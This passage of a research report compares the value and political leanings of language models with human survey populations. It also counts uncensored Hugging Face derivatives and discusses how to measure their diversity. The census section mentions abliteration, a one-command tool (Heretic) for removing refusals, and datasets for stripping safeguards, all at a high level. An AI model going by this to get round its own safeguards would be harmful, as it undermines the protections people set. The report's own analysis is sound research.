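Huang also ran two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, as a side experiment. Without reasoning, Qwen's ratings varied by 0.40 between equivalent forms, about twice as much as those of the least consistent closed model. With reasoning, they varied by 0.18, within the closed models' range. Without reasoning, Nemotron rated most dilemmas alike and shared only 22% of its variation with the closed models' average, compared with 69% with reasoning. A tester who used Nemotron only without reasoning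 would have concluded that it had a distinct moral viewpoint, although much of the apparent difference came from its barely distinguishing between dilemmas.

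## Value surveys and the spread found among people

Most of the studies so far compare models only with one another, so they can't show whether the differences between models are large or small. Barmettler compared 66 models with Swiss politicians and found that the models varied less than the politicians within four of six parties. Broader comparisons, using surveys of the general public, suggest that models' default answers cover a much narrower range of values than people's answers do, and that open-weight models do little to widen it.

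### What value surveys ask

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries how important God is in their lives, whether abortion can be justified and how proud they are of their nation. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found two main dimensions in the answers. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

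The European Social Survey, which began in 2002, asks about income differences, adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and trust in other people. It also describes fictional people and asks respondents how much each one is like them.

Researchers can give a model the questions from a value survey and measure how far its answers are from each respondent's. They can also place people and models on a shared dimension, or ask a model to answer as members of different social groups and check whether its answers differ between groups as they do in the survey.

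### Everyday requests put to people and models

The largest direct comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples. Participants chose between replies that a chatbot might give to everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on public speaking, rather than filling in a values questionnaire.

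Each participant saw 20 of 60 requests, with four replies to each. The open-weight Llama 3.3 70B wrote all four. The researchers picked three of these to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. For someone grieving, one reply might appeal to their faith and another might say that healing takes time. For 70% of the requests, the value dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's two.

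A secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A participant's score was the average of these values. Someone who made two secular-rational choices, one balanced and one traditional would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. The other dimension worked the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0.

In all five countries, the scores centred on the balanced position, but many participants fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. Scores were similar across countries, even though the original survey questions separate countries well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday requests are less political than questions about God or abortion.

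The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models, including closed assistants from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and open-weight models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Each model wrote 20 replies to each request. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced reply participants had seen, and the researchers scored the result as 1, 0.5 or 0.

In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of participants scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. This is a generous measure of overlap, because the two lowest scores could come from different models and a participant above both could still be far from any single model.

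Other features of the method exaggerate the contrast. The main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's ordinary reply, which Americans chose 61% of the time. If the requests were split evenly between the two dimensions, an average American's score on each would be based on fewer than three choices, while a model's would be based on about 21 requests. If people picked at random among the three scored replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.24 after three choices and 0.09 after 21, so some of the spread among people is due to chance. The judge also recorded only the direction of a model's lean, so a reply slightly more secular than the balanced one scored the same as a strongly secular one.

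Neither problem explains why models so rarely gave replies that favoured traditional or survival values. When the researchers sampled four replies from one model, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one favoured survival values in 30%. The judge agreed with the researchers' labels on 80–91% of test pairs, and random errors would have pulled the models' scores towards the middle rather than into one corner.

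### Whether open-weight models widened the cluster

Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for open-weight and closed models. Nearly all the English scores fell in one quadrant, so few open-weight scores can have fallen in the other three. The open-weight models may still have widened the spread of scores within the main quadrant.

Language made more difference. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models mostly stayed in the same quadrant but were slightly more spread out. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. The study doesn't establish whether such shifts come from different training text or a weaker command of Hindi.

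The similarity between models can also limit derivatives. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models towards each end of the two dimensions, using sets of four candidate replies from which a GPT-4o judge picked the one closest to the target. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when the target was traditional values:

| Source of the candidate replies | How often the new model's reply beat the original's as more traditional |
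|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 49% |
| 21 different models | 56% |
| One model told to write four replies with diverse values | 81% |

A result of 50% means no change. Candidates from 21 models were barely more useful than repeated samples from one, which is strong evidence that the models' default replies were alike. The third row shows that a single model could write traditional replies when asked for variety. The same judge chose the training examples and graded the results, so the percentages depend on what it classed as "traditional", but that applies equally to all three rows.

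Someone with a model's weights can therefore train it away from its default views, as happened with the partisan fine-tunes, but training it on ordinary replies from popular assistants may not change those views much.

### Which Europeans the models resemble

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten current models with the 50,116 respondents to the 2023–2024 European Social Survey, who lived in 29 European countries and Israel. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4. Each model answered each question 20 times in English, and the researchers used its most common answer. For each respondent and question, they calculated

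Match = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

If a person answers 2 and a model answers 4 on a five-point scale, the match is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The average match over all questions and respondents ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Both DeepSeek models scored 0.61, within the range of the closed models.

A high match score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares respondents' values. If respondents were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chose the midpoint would score 0.76 and one that always chose the same end would score 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which had the two highest scores, also tended to answer at the midpoint.

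The differences between social groups are more informative, because midpoint answers affect them less. The table shows some of these gaps, averaged over the ten models:

| Better-matched group | Worse-matched group | Difference in match |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.09 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.05 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People finding it hardest to manage | 0.04 |
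| Women | Men | 0.01 |

The models also matched more educated people better. These gaps are consistent but modest. On a five-point scale, the difference between Swedes and Bulgarians is a little under half a step per question. Reweighting respondents so that all the countries had a similar social make-up barely reduced the differences between countries.

Wightman and colleagues found that every model, open-weight or closed, matched the views of broadly the same groups better than those of others. Switching to DeepSeek would therefore not have given the worse-matched groups an assistant noticeably closer to their views. Age was an exception, since some models matched young people better and others matched older people better.

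Country and 15 social characteristics together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation in how well individuals matched a model. Most of the variation was therefore among people with the same nationality and background, which a comparison of group averages would miss. The comparison of individuals with models leaves out eight questions that at least one model never answered, many of them on controversial subjects.

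### Spread between models and variety within one

A group of models can differ widely from one another while each gives the same answer every time. The reverse can happen too. Suppose two groups of four models answer repeatedly whether adult children should put their parents' wishes before their own careers. The invented percentages show how often each model says yes:

| Group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Variance between models | Variance within models |
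|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but divided | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Alike but changeable | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of all the replies together is the variance between the models' averages plus the average variance within each model. This total is 0.25 in both groups because half the replies in each are yes and half are no. A user has to switch models to hear the other view in the first group, while in the second, switching doesn't help but asking the same model again might.

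Surveys of people usually record one answer per question from each person, so they can't fully separate lasting differences between people from variation in each person's own answers. In this respect, it is fair to compare them with one reply from each model, but not with hundreds of replies from a single model, which measure only how much that model's answers vary.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, resembles the first group. It had 20 models choose between two acceptable courses of action in 224 scenarios built around Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions. The share of secular or "emancipative" choices, meaning those that favour personal autonomy, equality and a say in decisions, ranged from 0.55 for Perplexity's Sonar Pro to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when a model received the same scenario at least 30 times, its answers agreed 91.7% to 100% of the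 time.

That consistency is largely a result of the researchers setting the temperature to zero. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that randomness adds little variety in values, because they sampled at a temperature of one and still found most replies on the same side.

A model can also give almost identical answers when a question is repeated, yet change them when its role changes. On average, the models made the secular or emancipative choice 57% of the time when acting as someone's agent, but 80% of the time when judging another person's behaviour. On the secular dimension, the Russian open-weight model A-vibe shifted by half the scale between roles.

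When each model's published results are averaged over the four roles, six open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, gpt-oss-120b, T-Lite, T-Pro and A-vibe) fall between 0.57 and 0.73, within the range of the closed models. Six models may be too few to show the full range of open-weight releases, but these results don't suggest that it is wider than the range of closed models.

Some of the spread between models could come from the order of the options. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where Didenko and colleagues could identify it automatically, and they did not reverse the order in the main test. Two of the 20 models, YandexGPT and Alice AI LLM, gave identical results on every scenario they answered, so the panel effectively contained 19. The researchers tested no people, so their results can't show whether a range of 0.55 to 0.84 is narrow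 compared with the range among people.

In the European study, the models differed more in how much their answers to the same question varied. About 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies differed from its most common answer, compared with about 25% of DeepSeek V4's. Many of DeepSeek's differing replies could be only one point away on the scale, so this doesn't show that it expresses a wider range of views.

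### Reproducing the differences between groups

A user could also try to get a population's range of views from one model by asking it to play many different people. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models and the closed GPT-5.6 Terra. The study used World Values Survey data from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, divided into as many as 687 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education. Each prompt was an unfinished interview in which the respondent had already given these details, and the model answered the next question, which was about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance or trust.

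The researchers measured the distance between two groups by how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one group's distribution into the other's. They then calculated a compression ratio:

A = median distance between the model's groups / median distance between the survey's groups.

A value below one means that the model flattened the differences between groups, and a value above one means that it exaggerated them. Suppose that in three real groups, 20%, 50% and 80% of people say that most people can be trusted. The pairwise distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, with a median of 0.3. If a model gives 40%, 50% and 60%, the distances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, with a median of 0.1, so A = 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33. The average across groups is 50% in both cases, so comparing only the averages would miss the flattening.

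Before any fine-tuning, the models showed smaller differences than people did in 43 of 52 tests, including every test on happiness and political ideology. The ratio of the models' differences to people's ranged from 0.07 to 1.68, and all nine ratios above one were for religious attendance or trust.

A ratio near 1 can still be misleading. If the model in the example gave 50%, 20% and 80%, the ratio would be exactly 1, even though the model had swapped the first two groups. Da Silva and colleagues therefore also checked whether the groups that were far apart in the survey were far apart in the model's answers. The correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of the nine tests with exaggerated differences, so most of the extra variation was between the wrong groups.

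Neither open-weight nor closed models had a clear advantage. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best combined score for accuracy, amount of variation and correct placement among the unmodified models on religious attendance and trust. Open-weight models did best on happiness and political ideology.

The researchers also fine-tuned German and Mexican versions of the six open-weight models on answers based on each country's overall survey results. They scored how closely each version reproduced the amount of variation between groups within its country, with 1 as a perfect match. The median score fell from 0.75 to 0.50 for Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 for Mexico. Either exaggerating or understating the variation lowers the score, so the fall doesn't show which of the two increased.

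When the models gave full answers, the Mexican versions moved slightly closer to the Mexican average, while the German versions moved away from the German average. A derivative trained to represent a country can therefore get closer to the country's average citizen while representing the differences between citizens less well. Training on one typical answer per question does little to preserve those differences. In a small test on one model, training on the full distribution of answers preserved more of the differences.

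### Whether an assistant should resemble a population

An assistant's job is to help its user, so it does not have to answer like a random member of the public. Some survey answers are wrong. For example, the European Social Survey asks whether climate change has natural or human causes, and a model that reproduced the whole range of replies would misinform many users. Developers may also have good reasons to give an assistant one steady default on subjects such as equal rights for gay people.

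The comparisons in this section measure the range of views but don't show what range is desirable. A narrow range might reflect accuracy on one question and a missing point of view on another. Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not recommend deploying models that serve only one set of values, including the ones they trained. A model must resemble a population for some uses, such as predicting survey results, but not for drafting emails.

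The choices that Zhang and colleagues left out of their main analysis also give some reason to doubt that a narrow default fails most people. Participants chose Llama's ordinary reply 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked at random from four replies. They may have liked its wording more than its values. Even with those choices included, a substantial share of people in every country leaned towards survival values, which the models seldom expressed by default.

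## Derivatives on the public hub: who is in the population and how wide it is

Official releases from different developers express a fairly narrow range of values, but the public hub also holds thousands of models that other people have altered. Two censuses show who makes these derivatives and which parent models they start from, but neither measured the models' opinions. A volunteer's leaderboard publishes political scores for derivatives, although its models are not a random sample.

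### Two censuses of uncensored models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, collected the records of 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face. A repository is a page that usually holds the files of one model. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "abliterated". The search terms also included "roleplay", so the collection probably contains some models built for interactive fiction whose makers never tried to remove refusals.

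10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched for a longer list of terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything published by 15 prolific builders. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% of them as false positives. These are the rest:

| Kind of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
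| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed re-uploads | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merges | 547 | 4% |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 | 1% |

An "original" here is the first version of an uncensored model, not the laboratory's release it was made from. The re-uploads are smaller copies of those originals, made to run on ordinary computers. Two thirds of the population are therefore copies whose makers did not try to change the model's behaviour. Sokhansanj found a similar emphasis on home use, with more than half of the repositories in GGUF, a file format designed for consumer hardware.

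The difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth, because the censuses used different search terms and filters. Both also leave out most derivatives, since the Qwen family alone has far more than either census found. A model trained to argue for one party would appear in either census only if its maker described it in words that matched the search terms or was already on the researchers' list.

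### Parent families and builders

Most uncensored models derive from a few model families. 10a Labs traced 57% of uncensored models to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones, with the remainder from elsewhere or unidentified. Meta's Llama accounts for 52% of the Western group, Google's Gemma for 17% and Mistral for 15%, while Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese group. Multiplying these shares gives roughly 30% of the population for Llama, 30% for Qwen, 10% for Gemma and 9% for Mistral.

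The effective number of families summarises this concentration. It is the number of equally common families that would be just as concentrated:

Effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

The shares of the four largest families give 1 / (0.30² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.09²), or about 5, and including the smaller families would lower this slightly. The population is therefore about as concentrated as one divided evenly among five families. Releases within a family can still differ in their views, as successive Qwen models do in their increasingly pro-Beijing framing.

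The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. This probably affects answers about Taiwan more than answers about taxes, because Chinese models resemble Western ones on most Western political questions. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Qwen's wide availability, since several leading builders still use mostly Western parent models.

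At least 1,055 accounts have produced an original uncensored model, and 61% of them have produced only one, while 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. The most prominent, huihui-ai, published 192, 61% of them derived from Chinese models. MuXodious altered models from 72 families in 79 days, and 83% of its parent models were Western.

Production of originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after November 2025, when builders began using Heretic, a free tool that abliterates a model with a single command. Builders used Heretic to make 54% of the new originals in the first quarter of 2026. Abliteration can shift a model's stance, as Ko's matched pairs showed, but makers cannot use it to teach a chosen viewpoint, so the increase in models does not imply an equal increase in sources of opinion.

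Re-uploading is even more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, including mradermacher with 2,905 and Triangle104 with 936. Triangle104's profile and models have since disappeared from the hub, so anyone repeating the census now would find a different population even if nobody had made a new model.

Counting copies also gives some builders much more weight than others. The average original has 2.4 compressed copies, while huihui-ai's originals have more than nine each, or about 1,800 in all. Huihui-ai made 6% of the originals, but its originals and their copies make up about 16% of the model repositories. If its models had an unusual stance on something, that stance would appear nearly three times as common in a survey of repositories as in a survey of originals.

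Model size may also affect the measured spread. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries, the largest share of any size range that 10a Labs reports. Small models often answered the moral and political surveys inconsistently, so random answers could account for much of the apparent variety in this population.

### The UGI Leaderboard

The *UGI-Leaderboard*, run by the Hugging Face user DontPlanToEnd, lists derivatives, official open-weight releases and closed models in one table. UGI stands for "Uncensored General Intelligence", and the main score combines how much information a model has about controversial subjects with how readily it provides that information. DontPlanToEnd keeps the main questions private so that builders can't train their models on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the results. One copy of the project's files records 675 changes,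 all made by DontPlanToEnd.

The political test is separate from the main score. In a planning discussion, *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, DontPlanToEnd first proposed the Political Compass Test because it is the best known. Another user objected that two axes could not capture complex ideologies, and DontPlanToEnd came to favour a quiz called 12axes. The later code in *Update app.py* contains twelve political axes, so the leaderboard very probably uses that quiz. A percentage on each axis shows how far the model leans towards the first of two opposed traits.

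Other scales are broader, such as one that runs from traditional values (low scores) to progressive values (high scores). Users can also sort the whole table by a single "Political Lean" figure. The code loads this figure precomputed from a data file, so the loading step doesn't show how much weight each axis has.

DontPlanToEnd proposed a system prompt that tells the model it is filling out a quiz and must reply only with one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". GPT and Claude answered the questions under this prompt without refusing. The planned test had no neutral option because some models might use one to avoid the question. DontPlanToEnd also preferred not to assign personas, to measure what each model "generally thinks". These choices are sensible for collecting default positions, although the test would have the usual weakness of forced choice.

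The leaderboard tests every local model at Q6_K, a compression setting that stores each parameter in a little over 6 bits. An earlier version used about 4 bits, but DontPlanToEnd wanted open-weight models to perform at their best beside the closed ones. Another user reported that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.06% on a general knowledge test at Q6_K and 65.23% at 8 bits. This small difference in knowledge doesn't show that compression leaves a model's opinions unchanged. Using one setting for every local model does make derivatives easier to compare with their parents.

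Another weakness is that the scores have no margins of error. A user in the planning discussion pointed out that one of the older scores, for willingness to answer, used only 11 questions, too few to separate a model that scored 10 out of 10 from one that scored 8.2. DontPlanToEnd replied that the models nearly always gave the same answers when retested. The user responded that the real uncertainty is whether a model would get the same score on different or reworded questions. The same objection applies to the political scores.

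Comparing the groups would be straightforward. A third-party viewer of the data, also called *UGI Leaderboard*, sorts entries into foundation models, fine-tunes and merges, and identifies closed models by their missing parameter counts. However, the table contains models that interested people submitted. For example, DontPlanToEnd recently received requests to evaluate an altered Gemma 4 model and Qwen3.6-27B. If builders are more eager to submit models with unusual politics, the fine-tunes in the table will look more varied than those on the hub generally. If they mostly submit models that score well on the main test, the fine-tunes could look less varied.

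User comments suggest that the highest-ranked models are not very diverse. In the thread *The new leader is fantastic!*, one user wrote that their favourite models ranked very high and "skewed towards neutral", and congratulated the builder SicariusSicariiStuff on having the only top model that leaned slightly positive. The user didn't say which political side "positive" meant, but the comment implies that nearly all the top models were on the other side.

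SicariusSicariiStuff says in the description of *Impish LLAMA 4B* that most of their models are centrist and lack the bias that many open-weight models inherit from closed ones. *Impish_LLAMA_4B_Abliterated* (2026) reports that an abliterated build's political result on the leaderboard differed markedly from its parent's, even though the two models' predictions were almost identical by the builder's measure. The second description gives no political scores, so it is only a hint that abliteration can affect more than refusals.

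The leaderboard is more current than an earlier volunteer project, AUTOMATIC1111's *Political compass for LLMs*. That web page lists quiz results for open models and has not been updated for more than two years.

For the surveys in the preceding sections, researchers picked well-known models, made their own, or compared a few pairs. None measured the values of a random sample of derivatives from the hub. Such a survey may exist, but without one, nobody can say how much opinions vary among typical derivatives.

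### Why a larger group looks wider

Comparing the most left-wing and most right-wing models in each group would make the hub look more politically varied simply because it has more models.

Suppose that the models' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Let x be a position on the political scale, in standard deviations from the average, and let Φ(x) be the probability that one model scores below it. With n models, x lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all n are below it, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, or all n are above it, which has probability (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ. Adding up the chance that each position lies inside the range gives the expected width:

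Expected range = standard deviation × ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx.

The last two columns below apply this to the standard deviations that Sakhawat and colleagues' data give for the economic axis of the Political Compass, 0.8 for 13 open-weight releases and 1.7 for 13 closed assistants:

| Number of models | Expected range, in standard deviations | Points, if the standard deviation is 0.8 | Points, if it is 1.7 |
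|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 11.0 |

The 13 closed assistants in that survey had a range of 6.1 points. A thousand derivatives as alike as the official open-weight releases would have an expected range of 5.2 points, nearly as wide, although their standard deviation would be less than half as large. Because range tends to grow with sample size, a thousand derivatives exactly as varied as the closed assistants would have a range of about 11 points, and comparing ranges alone would make the hub look almost twice as diverse.

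Measurement error also widens the range as more models are tested. If a thousand models had identical views but each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the expected range would still be 3.2 points. The models at the two ends would be those with the largest errors in each direction. Retesting them on new questions would reveal this, since their scores should move back towards the average.

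Real scores don't follow a perfect normal distribution. The scale has fixed ends, and a few deliberately partisan models could lie far from everything else. The range would then be real but would describe only those few models. A tester can avoid the effect of group size by comparing standard deviations, or by repeatedly drawing 13 derivatives at random and averaging their ranges. The distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles also works for large groups, because in a normal distribution it stays at about 2.6 standard deviations however many models there are.

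### Variety between and within parent families

Even a large standard deviation doesn't show that derivatives have added anything, because their parents may already have differed. As with repeated replies from one model, a tester can split the total variance, this time by parent family:

Total variance = variance of the family averages + average variance within families.

Both terms give larger families more weight. In the two invented hubs below, each of three families has four models, with economic scores on the Political Compass scale:

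| Hub | Family A | Family B | Family C | Variance between families | Variance within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | −5.5, −5, −5, −4.5 | −3.5, −3, −3, −2.5 | −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5 | 2.67 | 0.13 |
| Varied derivatives | −8, −6, −4, −2 | −6, −4, −2, 0 | −4, −2, 0, 2 | 2.67 | 5.00 |

In the first hub, 96% of the variance is between families, so a user could find nearly all of the variety by trying one model from each family. In the second hub, only 35% is between families, and most of the variety comes from how people modified the parent models.

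Near-copies also make a survey less informative than the number of models suggests. If n is the total number of models, m the number in each family, and ρ the share of the variance that lies between families, then

Effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

The effective number of models is the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise estimate of the average. For the first hub, it is 12 / (1 + 3 × 0.96), or about 3, which is the number of families. For the second, it is about 6. Adding a hundred more near-copies to each family in the first hub would still leave the effective number at about 3.

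If compressed re-uploads answer like the models they copy, the 11,635 originals and re-uploads in the 2026 census contain at most 3,471 distinct sets of opinions. There are probably far fewer, because several builders often abliterate the same parent. Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, which the company Venice.ai commissioned, has 73 re-uploads. A tester who picked a repository at random would be 74 times as likely to get some version of it as to get any given model with no re-uploads.

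Compressed copies don't always behave like the original. For example, censorship returned in the compressed version of R1 1776. A tester who gets unusual answers from a compressed copy should attribute them to compression, rather than to a viewpoint the uploader meant to offer, until the full-precision model gives the same answers.

For the hub to be as varied as the closed assistants, a typical derivative would have to be about 1.5 points from its family's average on the 20-point scale. This estimate uses the variance formula and assumes that the variance among the official open-weight releases is a fair guide to the variance between families. The releases have a standard deviation of 0.8, or a variance of 0.64, while the closed assistants have a standard deviation of 1.7, or a variance of about 2.9. The difference of about 2.25 is the average variance needed within families, and its square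 root is 1.5.

Fine-tuning can move a model that far, but some of the large shifts that Kamal and colleagues measured may reflect less reliable answers rather than new opinions. No study in the preceding sections measured how far abliteration moves a model on this scale. The 1.5-point target is also rough, because the 13 official releases don't represent the families in proportion to how often builders use them.

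### Counting models or counting downloads

Counting each model once measures what a determined user could find, while weighting by downloads comes closer to measuring what people actually use. The two can give very different results. In this invented example, five models have economic scores between −5 and +7:

| Model | Score | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | 90,000 |
| B | −4 | 8,000 |
| C | −4 | 1,500 |
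| D | 0 | 400 |
| E | +7 | 100 |

If every model counts once, the average is −1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4. Weighted by downloads, the average is −4.9 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The effective number of models, calculated from the squared download shares as for families above, is only 1.2. Model E offers a right-wing alternative, but it accounts for only one download in a thousand.

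Downloads on the real hub are also concentrated. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers accounted for more than 60% of downloads in the 2025 census. Models at the political extremes may have few users. For example, the community account BasedAGI lists 121 downloads for its compressed copy of a model named "Evil-Alpaca-Right-Lean" and 437 for its copy of a general-purpose uncensored Gemma. The Alpaca model's name suggests a political purpose but doesn't show how the model would score, and other copies may have more downloads.

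Hugging Face's download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Sokhansanj points out that they count downloads, not people, so one person who starts a new cloud machine every day may add to the total each time. If a company downloads a model once and then serves it to thousands of customers, the count leaves out those customers. Some repositories hide their counts, and those with several versions of a model report a single total, which makes it hard to tell which version people wanted.

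10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on uncensored models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 30% of them used the Dolphin family. The main reason was that Dolphin is readily available through Ollama, a separate service for running models at home. Ollama is mentioned in the instructions of 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Weighting by Hugging Face downloads alone would therefore miss much of Dolphin's use.
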